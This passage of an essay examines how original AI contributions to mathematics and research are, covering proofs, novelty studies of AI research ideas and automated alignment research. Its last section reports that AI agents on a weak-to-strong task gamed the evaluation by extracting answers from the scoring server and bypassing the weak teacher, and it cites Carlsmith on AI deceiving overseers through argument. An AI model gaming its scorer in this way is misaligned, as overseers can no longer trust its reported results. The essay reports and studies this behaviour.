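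People contributed more to this proof than to the other results. According to Quanta Magazine, it needed the expertise of the person guiding Claude. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes Steven Strogatz describing Alpöge and Claude as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". Alpöge brought a plan he had been preparing for since he was a student, so it's hard to say how much of the central idea was Claude's.

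The proof fits best in grade 2 for now, because it carries Stepanov's method from one setting to another using tools people had already built. But it is the most likely of these results to move up. If mathematicians extract a general notion of what replaces a repeated root over the whole numbers, and use it on other problems, that notion would clearly be a new concept. Maynard thinks the proof could rank among the absolute pinnacles of mathematics once people understand it properly.

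Researchers could also use the Lean code to measure how many layers of new concepts the proof builds on top of one another, which is relevant to Steven Byrnes's argument. A program can trace which definitions depend on which, but researchers would have to exclude the many that are only bookkeeping.

### Two algorithms

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether $n$ true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "$x$ is true, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true". Trying every choice takes about $2^n$ steps. Cleverer algorithms had brought this down to roughly $1.31^n$, which is still exponential. Around the turn of the century, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was that exponential growth is unavoidable, meaning that for some number $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm could solve 3-SAT in fewer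 than $2^{\varepsilon n}$ steps.

On 26 October OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation, an algorithm that takes $2^{o(n)}$ steps, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$. If the exponent grew like $\sqrt{n}$, for example, going from 100 variables to 400 would double it instead of quadrupling it. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the result came with a Lean proof, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Many theorems about the difficulty of other problems lose support because they assumed the hypothesis. The most famous question in the field, whether P equals NP, remains open.

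Anthropic had been working on the same problem. Its *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of an algorithm on 16 October with no human input. So two labs' models solved the problem at about the same time, after people had believed for some 25 years that no such algorithm existed. That belief may partly explain why people hadn't found one, since a researcher who is confident that an algorithm is impossible has little reason to look for it.

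The second result concerns minimum spanning trees. Given a set of towns and the cost of a cable between each pair that could be connected, the problem is to connect all the towns as cheaply as possible. Prim's algorithm, one of the algorithms that researchers tried to make small models forget, solves this problem. Any method has to look at every possible cable, so its running time must be at least proportional to the number of possible cables. In 1995 Karger, Klein and Tarjan matched this limit with an algorithm that makes random choices. Whether an algorithm could do so without randomness remained open for decades.

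Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on 23 November. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they verified, simplified and clarified its work. Scott Aaronson, writing about the paper in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), says that using AI like this has become standard in the field. A year earlier, he had written about GPT-5 contributing a single step of a proof.

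Khanna and colleagues explain unusually clearly where the ideas came from, but their account doesn't settle how different in kind those ideas are from earlier ones. Grade 1 is the cautious choice for both algorithms, because each answers a precise question in terms computer scientists already used, and neither has yet given the field a concept to use elsewhere. That could easily change for the 3-SAT algorithm, because an algorithm that contradicts such a strong expectation presumably exploits some structure that people had overlooked.

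### Whether solving problems is enough

All of these results are at grade 1 or 2. They show that recombining known ideas can produce something important, but they don't refute the stricter form of the second premise, that an imitator never changes the concepts it works with, because none of the proofs clearly needed such a change. The models were also trained heavily by reward, so the results are not pure tests of imitation.

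Several mathematicians object more broadly that AI answers questions but does not build theories or find good questions to ask. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, credits Matthew Ballard with observing that AI solutions are similar in character. The models were trained on the entire literature and never tire, so they solve the problems that yield to some combination of available techniques. Reinforcement learning rewards each move only according to whether the attempt succeeds. Avigad thinks this produces "superhuman cleverness" but may miss creativity and strategy.

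His counterexample is Bernhard Riemann, who introduced the manifold, a general notion of curved space, in a lecture he had to give in the 1850s to qualify as a teacher at Göttingen. The lecture was published in 1868, after Riemann's death, and decades later Einstein built general relativity on the geometry that came out of it. Avigad and Ballard point out that no reinforcement learning setup could have scored Riemann's choices, because the benefits were too diffuse and took too long to arrive.

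That's true, but nobody rewarded Riemann for general relativity either. He must have relied on a sense of which ideas were promising, and a model might acquire that sense too, as it might acquire Einstein's tastes in physics. Avigad also quotes Felix Klein, who recalled that young mathematicians of his day found the lecture dark and difficult, yet of "unfathomable depth". So people could tell that Riemann's ideas were promising long before they had any applications. In principle, developers could train models on judgements like Klein's, with the same risks as the critic models discussed earlier.

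In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026), a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, argues from his own career that proving theorems is the wrong thing to count. He says one of his best results was shockingly easy to prove and even fairly easy to state. The hard part was sensing that "something like" it ought to be true, and finding definitions that made it easy to express. Other mathematicians took up those definitions, which ended up in a 700-page book. Bessis agrees with Bill Thurston that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. He thinks his profession gives too much credit for proofs and none for definitions, so AI could wreck its system of rewards while hardly affecting what mathematics is for.

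This is a persuasive account of what mathematicians should value but a weaker argument about what AI can do, partly because of Bessis's own example. He used one of the definitions as the "magic ingredient" in his proof of a classical conjecture, the result that made his name. If good definitions help people prove hard theorems, then a system rewarded only for proofs is still indirectly rewarded for finding good definitions. However, a model that can write 17 million lines without getting tired needs them less than Bessis did. That may be why the first Riemann proof was so long, and its rapid shortening shows how much of it was unnecessary.

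The lack of understanding is already a practical problem. In August Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", roughly a way of doing calculus on it with complex numbers. The paper, written using Claude, is nearly 100 pages long. Experts told Quanta Magazine that the early signs were good, but one found the paper so badly written that it would take a while to check. Radziwiłł complained that the Riemann proof does nothing to answer "why?", and he regards answering that question as the purpose of mathematics and of science generally.

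Tao had raised a related worry on 3 September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The open question was whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. Tao (2026) pointed out that the answer has little practical value, since engineers and weather forecasters already know how well the equations work. An AI solution could therefore settle the question in a way that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances".

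Five days later OpenAI announced a solution, which intensified comparisons with chess and Go, according to De Toffoli and Duede's *After Math* (2026). The solution allowed an external force to act on the fluid and used an approach developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Scientific American. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had just made the same approach work for several related equations, also with AI. Tao (2026) explained that the approach adds small, fast ripples to a slower flow, which amplifies them until they take over, and then repeats the process at a smaller scale. Buckmaster emphasized in Scientific American that the key ideas belong to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster, again with heavy use of AI, proved blow-up without an external force, and Tao noted that they had followed one of the expected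 paths.

These results are grade 1, though extremely difficult. They fit the objection well because people supplied the theory and AI helped complete the work.

There is less evidence for the other half of the objection, that AI doesn't pose good questions. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, report that language models can now produce a decent result, and sometimes an excellent one, within an hour. They think mathematicians will still need to formulate questions and decide which ones matter. But they concede that AI may eventually become better at this too, and they base their argument on the purpose of mathematics, which is to expand human knowledge and not just to accumulate theorems. That would be a reason to keep employing mathematicians even if the models could do everything.

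AI systems have produced few good questions partly because labs have mostly asked them for answers, and there has been little reward for good questions. Erdős's problems were convenient because they vary widely in difficulty and the mathematician Thomas Bloom had collected over a thousand of them on a website, with their status marked. Nobody has an equally convenient way to score a question.

### Looking for a concept that caught on

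Three results from 2026 come closest to grade 3, which requires a new concept that other people go on to use.

The unit distance proof is the best documented case, because four mathematicians built on its methods almost immediately. But they adopted a technique, and number theorists already knew its parts.

Another candidate is Erdős Problem 1196, about collections of whole numbers such as {2, 5, 9, 21} in which no number divides another. Liam Price, who had studied some mathematics at college but left before finishing, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro. For 60 years, people had generally started from Erdős's probability-based framing. The model took a different route and found a proof less than a page long. Jared Lichtman of Stanford called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's joke that God keeps a book of the most elegant proofs. Lichtman, Tao, Price and others then wrote a joint paper on it.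 A new framing that lets people solve a previously unsolved problem is close to the definition of a conceptual breakthrough, although this one is small and uses existing mathematics.

Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof begins with a "Stepanov determinant", an AI-generated construction that OpenAI announced on 6 October. By 16 November, he and Claude had turned the idea into a proof of the hypothesis, a much bigger result. As its name suggests, the construction owes much to earlier work, and so far the follow-up has mostly come from one mathematician and another AI system.

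None of these is a concept like the manifold or the matrix. François Charton, an engineer at the AI company AxiomMath, said in May that theory building was "completely out of reach right now", and that he expected breakthroughs to depend on mathematicians for some time. Bloom said at about the same time that he knew of nothing interesting AI had done in category theory, the most abstract of the major fields. Both men spoke before the autumn, but nothing since clearly contradicts Charton.

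However, seven months is a short time for researchers to adopt a new idea. Riemann's lecture on manifolds took about fourteen years to reach print, so a strict observer in the 1850s would also have found no one using the concept. Mathematicians have had the Riemann proof for about two weeks, and most of those who might extract a concept from it are still trying to follow the outline.

### The pace of discovery and the record of forecasts

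METR's August note, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, reports that researchers disclosed 36 vulnerabilities in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, in the first half of 2026, compared with nine in all of 2025. New combinatorics papers on the main mathematics preprint server nearly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July. A count of papers doesn't measure their value, so METR also checked famous lists of open problems and found three that AI had helped resolve during the year. One was the Jacobian conjecture about polynomial maps, to which Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample in July, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. METR called the evidence from these lists weak.

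Some of the note was out of date within weeks. It recorded that six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems were open and that AI had not helped solve any of the problems David Hilbert posed in 1900. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. The note also found that progress had not sped up in lowering the exponent for matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices. People had made six improvements since 2010, which together lowered the exponent by 0.0024, to about 2.371. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI then lowered it to 2.25 and proved that it can go no lower. This reduction is about 50 times as large as the previous six combined.

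One possible explanation METR gives for the change since 2025 is the shift from imitating human text to training with verifiable rewards, which bears on the first premise. METR also observes that when a science has a single number to track, the number usually comes from problems whose solutions are easy to check. The discoveries METR can count are therefore the kind AI is best at.

Headlines report the successes, which are a small share of the attempts. In January a team led by Google DeepMind reported running its Gemini models on 700 of Erdős's open problems, which yielded four new solutions and nine that people had already published and forgotten. In May another DeepMind team solved nine out of 353, or about 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Those rates are low, but few mathematicians could solve nine such problems in a career. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is good evidence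 that AI doesn't only solve problems that happen to suit it, because, as Eliezer Yudkowsky noted afterward, people had been naming that problem in advance for decades.

In April 2025 Dwarkesh Patel remarked that models had memorised basically every known fact and yet had not, as far as he knew, "made a single new discovery". Cole Wyeth had made the same point more sharply earlier that year. Their scepticism was roughly fair at the time, apart from small results like FunSearch's cap set, but badly wrong as a forecast. The unit distance proof came about 13 months after Patel's remark, and the Riemann hypothesis was resolved six months after that.

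Professional forecasters didn't do much better. Mowshowitz shows that just before the announcement, users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved in about 2035. As recently as July, they had expected it to take until the 2040s. He cautions that many of them don't update their predictions often, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. When asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, Claude gave 0.05%.

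Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scores 18 months of forecasts and finds that almost everyone underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, and AI experts did too, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Even Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September.

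In 2025, a participant suggested to Wyeth that models might settle conjectures without ever contributing a new mathematical concept. This is the version of scepticism that has survived, and it deserves some credit for lasting through a year in which most other predictions about the limits of AI failed. But Todd's review covers quantities that are easy to measure, such as benchmark scores and revenue. A forecast about concepts is much harder to score, because someone would first have to decide which new ideas count as concepts, and mathematicians might not agree about that for years.

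## How original AI research ideas are when no proof can settle them

In most fields, people first judge an idea by reading about it and learn whether it was good only after months of experiments, if ever. Much alignment research works this way. Studies of AI-written ideas in such fields have measured whether an idea looks new to experts, whether it works, whether someone had already published it, and how much it resembles the model's other ideas. The results depend heavily on which of these the researchers measured.

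### Ideas on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the best-known comparison of human and AI research ideas in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They paid 49 researchers in language processing to each write a proposal for a new prompting technique, a way of instructing language models that gets better answers. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same seven topics, including factuality, bias and mathematics. For each topic, it read abstracts of related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates and chose the best in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style so that the writing wouldn't reveal whether a human or the agent wrote it, and 79 experts scored the proposals blind.

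Reviewers gave the AI proposals an average novelty score of 5.64 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the human ones 4.84. The difference was statistically significant under three tests. Reviewers rated the AI proposals slightly less feasible, but that difference could be due to chance.

The comparison probably favored the model a little. Its proposals were the best of thousands, while 37 of the 49 people thought of their idea on the spot. On average, the people ranked their idea in about the top 43% of those they had worked on. Reviewers also agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. Si and colleagues split each proposal's reviewers into two halves and used one half's scores to pick out the best and worst quarters of the proposals. The other half agreed with those picks 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, reviewers of papers submitted to major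 conferences agree 66% to 72% of the time.

A novelty rating measures whether an idea surprised someone who knows the field. The idea may still be in a paper the reviewer hasn't read, or it may not work. A technique that nobody has tried because it is obviously hopeless could be rated very novel. The rating is also a poor guide to the grade of novelty, since a surprising new prompting technique can still be a new result by known means.

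### Ideas carried out

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out proposals from the first study, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. They assigned the proposals at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours each on average and wrote a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas had come from. These are the average scores before and after:

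| Score out of 10 | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude only that the AI ideas lost their lead.

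Reviewers of a proposal tend to assume the method will work. One wrote that an AI idea would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished projects could see that many methods barely helped, took too many resources to run or had not been properly compared with earlier work. Six of the AI proposals included studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

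The fall in the AI ideas' novelty scores is odd, because running an experiment can't change whether an idea is new. Stricter reviewers don't explain it, since the human ideas kept their novelty scores. Perhaps a full paper with working code makes it easier to recognise a familiar method under an unfamiliar name.

Scores before and after were only weakly related in most cases, and for the AI ideas, higher excitement scores beforehand went with somewhat lower ones afterwards. This is bad news for conceptual alignment research, because much of it never gets an "after" score, so its reviewers can only make the kind of judgment the first panel made.

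However, both studies used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now many generations old, and tested only prompting. The 2026 studies discussed below test newer models, but nobody in those studies spent a hundred hours trying out a model's idea, so they can't show whether the gap between how promising a model's ideas look and how well they work has closed.

### Borrowed ideas

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-written research documents contained unacknowledged borrowing and to look for the sources. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents with a slightly cheaper version of Si and colleagues' agent, again running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other 14 were examples that the developers of two AI research systems had chosen to publish.

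The experts gave a document a 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 if it took a large part of its method from two or three. Of the 50 documents, 36% got a 4 or a 5. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed the overlap for 24% of the 50 documents. Only two documents got a 1, which meant completely original.

One of the confirmed cases was a showcase proposal from Si and colleagues' first study, called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". It describes a way to estimate the uncertainty of a language model's answers, and every step corresponds to a step in a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun. The proposal calls their weighted adjacency matrix a "resonance graph". The reviewers in the first study had not noticed the overlap.

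The agent already checked for copying by searching an academic database for similar papers and having Claude compare them with the proposal, but this check removed only about 1% of proposals. To find out why, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the copying 89% of the time when it was given the original paper, but only 51% when it had to find the original itself.

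All 50 documents in the study came from AI, so it has no human comparison. People who expect plagiarism will also tend to find it. In at least four cases, researchers who wrote the supposed source thought the experts' score was too high by two points or more. Human proposals also have precursors that were overlooked. In the first rating study, which covered human and AI proposals, 80 of 298 reviews linked to existing papers to argue that an idea was not new.

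A score of 5 means the document contributed essentially no new method. A score of 4, for combining methods from two or three sources without credit, is harder to interpret, because people also combine methods when they carry a tool into a new field. A hostile reader might have given the alignment method called debate a 4 if its inventors hadn't credited Go programs and complexity theory. Failing to credit sources is a real fault, but it isn't evidence that the combination was worthless.

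### Ideas that resemble each other

Si and colleagues' agent produced 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 were distinct. The rest were near-duplicates, even though the prompt listed the titles of previous ideas and asked the model not to repeat them. New ideas became rarer as the agent went on, and the number of distinct ideas levelled off.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) looked for a similar narrowness in nine newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They started with 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired each one. They gave each model the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked it to propose an idea. Another model then sorted the human and AI ideas by the kind of gap they aimed to fill and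 the kind of method they used.

12% of the human papers set out to connect separate bodies of work, compared with 47% to 64% of the AI ideas, depending on the model. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5% of the human papers and 23% to 39% of the AI ideas. Chen and colleagues also reduced each idea from people and from two of the models to one sentence. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34% of the AI sentences and 2% of the human ones. People were about ten times as likely to "replace" or "decouple" something, which usually means questioning a particular part of an existing method.

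To compare whole distributions, Chen and colleagues used the total variation distance,

$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |P(c) - Q(c)|,$$

where $P(c)$ and $Q(c)$ are the shares of human and AI ideas in category $c$. It is the share of one side's ideas that would have to change category for the two to match. For the kind of gap, even the closest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was at 0.35.

Letting a model reason at length before answering made this worse, raising the share of bridging ideas from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the two models where the researchers tried it. Basing the ideas on summaries of the full papers instead of the abstracts didn't help either. Poor quality doesn't explain the pattern, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more precise than the human papers in naming the obstacle it wanted to remove, according to the model that scored them.

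The task may encourage bridging, because anyone given six papers and asked for the gaps across them will be tempted to connect them. The original papers were not written that way. But Chen and colleagues tried other wordings and saw the same preference. The study also compared first attempts by AI with human ideas that had passed peer review.

In 2025 Jiang and colleagues suggested that asking several different models might not be an easy way to get more variety, because the models' answers to open-ended questions are so alike that they resemble a hive mind. Bisht and colleagues tested this in science with 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. Each model read 102 papers in materials science and biology and proposed ten new hypotheses for each paper.

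The researchers turned every hypothesis into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. For the materials papers, two hypotheses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.72, and two from different companies' models had 0.64. Hypotheses about different papers had 0.39. They also calculated an effective number of distinct hypotheses,

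$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big),$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities divided by the number of hypotheses. Ten identical hypotheses give $V = 1$, and ten that have nothing in common give $V = 10$. Ten hypotheses from one model came to 2.9, and one from each of ten models came to only 3.6. For the biology papers, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

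No people took part in this experiment, so it can't show that models' suggestions are more alike than scientists' would be. Ten materials scientists who had just read the same paper might also suggest many of the same next steps.

Imitation alone is a poor explanation for these results. A perfect imitator of scientific papers would propose bridges about as often as scientists do, but the models propose them about four or five times as often. The results therefore give less support than they seem to for the sceptic's claim that imitators combine what they have read. Bisht and colleagues attribute the narrowness to the later stage in which developers train models towards answers that human raters prefer, and cite earlier evidence that this reduces variety. They did not test base models, which would have been the obvious way to check. If they are right, changing that later training might reduce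 the narrowness.

The pattern is also only a tendency. Between a third and a half of the models' ideas were not bridges, and some of those involved questioning an assumption or replacing a mechanism.

### Letting the field decide later

Ratings depend on opinion, and carrying out ideas is slow. Backtesting, which investors use to try out trading strategies on old prices, is a way round both problems. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, applied it to research questions in astronomy:

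1. Choose a past date, such as the end of 2020, and collect the papers published before it.
2. Have a system write research questions using only those papers, and allow no changes afterwards.
3. Collect the papers from the following years, and find the eight most similar to each question.
4. Have a judge read their abstracts and decide whether the field answered the question, made progress on it, posed it without resolving it or ignored it.
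5. Have the judge also decide whether later work supported or refuted the assumption behind the question.

*Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) describes a system that looks for weak points in the literature. One of its questions was whether the planet HD 209458 b has as little water in its atmosphere as a 2017 paper reported, or whether the method of analysis had produced that result. By 2025, three independent analyses had found a normal amount of water. But the system's original wording assumed the low water level was real. People who knew the later literature changed the wording before the question was frozen, and Mao acknowledges that the refutation could not have counted without that change. The example is therefore weak evidence about the system, though it illustrates the scoring well.

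A larger test compared five ways of producing questions, with 125 questions from each:

| Source of the questions | Field engaged | Answered | Assumption refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Conflicts found by a simple program, worded by GPT-4.1 | 74% | 39% | 13% |
| The same conflicts in a fixed template | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| Highly cited papers in a fixed template | 87% | 26% | 3% |
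| Random papers in a fixed template | 73% | 11% | 0% |

The program looked for pairs of abstracts about the same planet or star in which one reported a substance and the other did not. On its own, GPT-4.1 wrote broad questions about fashionable topics, and only 5% of them named a specific object. Almost any later paper counts as engaging with such a question, but few settle it. The model was not detectably better than a template filled in with random papers on the stricter measure of how many questions the field answered. It did much better when given a specific conflict to put into words.

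A model being backtested may already know what happened after the cutoff. GPT-4.1, for example, was trained on data up to June 2024, so it may know about later work even when told to use only papers up to 2020. A model trained only on text from before the cutoff would avoid this, but such models are still very weak. Mao instead repeated the test with cutoffs of 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024. GPT-4.1 could not have read the papers that came after the last cutoff, so if memory had been helping it, its questions should have done worse there. The field answered 16% of its questions from the last cutoff, compared with 15% from the earlier ones. Later work refuted the assumptions of only two questions from GPT-4.1 alone. Both came from the 2010 cutoff, where it had the most hindsight, but two cases are too few to show anything.

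That is reassuring about GPT-4.1 on this task, but a stronger model might remember more and use it better. So in August 2026 Mao published 200 questions to score against papers from 2027 to 2030, which no present model can have read.

The scores are shaky. Two human annotators who independently labelled 90 questions reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.17, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two leading AI models reached 0.60 with each other, so checking only agreement between models would have made the labels look far more reliable than they are. When Mao gave the automatic judge papers belonging to a different question, 20% of the time it still marked the field as having engaged. The main comparison, between GPT-4.1 alone and GPT-4.1 with a conflict to describe, came out the same way under three different judges, but it covers only one field and one older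 model, and is the work of one researcher.

A deeper problem with using the method to judge new concepts is that it rewards questions a field was about to ask anyway. A backtest with the four-year windows that Mao used would have recorded that nobody noticed Riemann's lecture on manifolds. In a small, young field like alignment, a question can also go unanswered because too few people work there.

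### Failure and sameness

Some AI-generated ideas look new but fail. A separate problem is that the ideas tend to resemble one another. The evidence for the first problem comes mainly from a 2024 model, while the second also appears in several models from 2026.

For a field short of concepts, clustering is the more serious problem. Most research ideas fail, whoever has them, and a field can put up with that as long as somebody finds out. But testing can't recover an idea that nobody proposed. Suppose one distinct idea in a thousand contains a useful new concept. If a model writes 4,000 ideas and only 200 are distinct, the chance that at least one of them is useful is

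$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%.$$

With 4,000 distinct ideas, it would be about 98%. This calculation still favors the model, because it assumes that the 200 ideas are spread evenly over the possibilities. If the useful concept requires dropping an assumption, and the model nearly always proposes combining things, asking it 40,000 times may not help.

Trying out all 200 ideas would take around 20,000 hours of expert work at the rate in Si and colleagues' study, or about ten years for one person. Where code can run the experiments, an automated alignment researcher could presumably do it much faster. Bad ideas are a bigger problem where only argument can expose them, because persuasive mistakes take up the time of the few people able to spot them. Clustering adds to this problem, because if models from different companies tend toward the same ideas, one model's positive rating of another's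 idea is weak evidence that the idea is good.

Researchers may be able to reduce clustering by changing what they ask for. In Chen and colleagues' study, rewording a general request for ideas made little difference. In Mao's study, GPT-4.1 asked much sharper questions after a very simple program gave it a specific conflict to work on. Alignment has fewer conflicting measurements than astronomy, but plenty of stated assumptions. Researchers could give a model one assumption at a time and ask what would follow if it were false.

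## Which alignment research can be checked, and what AI has done of it

A bad research idea does little harm if people can easily find out that it is bad. Testing an idea in alignment might take half an hour on one graphics processor, or it might require deploying a system that could be dangerous. During 2026, AI agents did a lot of easily checked work, and some of it beat what experienced people proposed. They have achieved much less where checking is hard, and some researchers think that relying on AI there could leave people confident in wrong conclusions.

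### From a score to an argument

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind is "number go up" work, where a figure either improves or doesn't. Next comes normal science, which people judge by experiment or, in mathematics, by proof. Conceptual research comes last, because people can only think about it and argue. Counting proof separately from experiment gives four kinds of alignment research:

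| How people check it | Example | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A score | Making a model flatter its users less on a fixed test | Whether the test measures the right thing |
| An experiment | Seeing whether training on insecure code makes a model misbehave elsewhere | Why it happened, and whether stronger models would do the same |
| A formal proof | Showing which problems a judge can settle by watching two perfect debaters | Whether real debaters resemble the perfect ones |
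| Argument alone | Explaining why a method would fail on systems that don't exist yet | Whether the explanation is right |

Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science, and that experimental alignment research has some advantages over biology or neuroscience. Researchers can inspect and alter everything inside a model, and they can run experiments at computer speed. The experiments also often need less computing power than research on making AI more capable, although that would change if researchers had to repeat pre-training many times. He is much less impressed by people's record in philosophy and in forecasting the distant future, where disagreements persist. But he notes that philosophers agree fairly well about which papers are good, even when they disagree about the answers.

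Carlsmith lists logical induction as conceptual work, although its inventors proved many theorems about it. A proof checker could confirm every theorem, but that would not show that the definition captures what it means to reason well about unproved statements. Debate and mesa-optimisation are on the same list, so all three alignment ideas graded earlier came from the part of the field that was hardest to check at the time. Researchers have since found ways to test some such ideas, but Carlsmith still counts work as conceptual if the test comes too late to help people decide whether to rely on it.

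The ordering also matters if an AI is trying to deceive people. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith asks whether a team of Einsteins could convince the rest of physics of a false theory while the other physicists were watching for deception. He expects people's intuitions to differ, but thinks experiments and proofs would leave the team much less room to deceive than verbal argument.

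### Nine agents and a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The weak model, or teacher, had half a billion parameters, and the stronger one, or student, had four billion. The student had to learn which of two chatbot replies people preferred, using only the teacher's labels, which were often wrong.

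Success was the "performance gap recovered":

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{strong}} - s_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $s$ is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, $s_{\text{weak}}$ is the teacher's own accuracy, and $s_{\text{strong}}$ is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the student could reach 80% with correct labels, the student recovers 0.23 of the gap if it scores 64.6% and 0.97 if it scores 79.4%.

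Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of total agent time and a cost of about $18,000.

Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings with the others, and a server that scored its attempts. The researchers gave each one a vague hint about where to start, such as using interpretability tools (tools for examining a model's internal activity) or changing the weight of different training examples. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without the hints the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Studies of AI-written proposals have found similar clustering, and here a one-line hint greatly reduced it. Prescribing a fixed sequence of steps hindered the agents,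 because they went straight into full training runs. When they could choose their own steps, they tried an experiment that needed little compute before committing to a larger one.

The human baseline was weak. Two people spent a week on four existing methods, while the agents had 800 hours and could ask for a score as often as they liked. Some of the 0.97 must therefore come from keeping whatever happened to do well on that test, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. How well the methods worked elsewhere is better evidence.

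The researchers applied the best method to two new tasks, changing only its settings. It recovered 0.94 of the gap in judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 in judging computer code, which was still about twice the human baseline. A second method recovered 0.75 in maths but made the student worse at code. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which are poor for code. The researchers also used Anthropic's production systems to try a method on Claude Sonnet 4. That method had scored 0.78 earlier, but here it improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. The researchers suspect their way of reading off the model's opinions was too crude, but they tested only one method at that scale.

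The agents also cheated. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it stopped using the teacher. On the code task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing a single prediction, resubmitting, and seeing whether the score went up. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Clear rules helped, since a method that ignored the teacher was obviously not a way of learning from it.

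### How new the winning methods were

The method that scored 0.78 estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples, uses Bayes' rule to combine that estimate with the student's own initial predictions, trains the student on the result, and repeats. Statisticians have long combined unreliable reports in much the same way.

Another method scored 0.62 using epiplexity, a measure of learnable structure that Kolter and Wilson proposed. The method measures how far the student's error on each example falls during training, and relies less on the labels where the student learned little. Using a recent theoretical concept to clean up bad labels is a good small example of grade 2, a known idea in a new place. A third method, "Overlap Density", keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit how the strong model already groups them internally. Its parts are standard statistical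 measures, though Wen and colleagues call the method alien.

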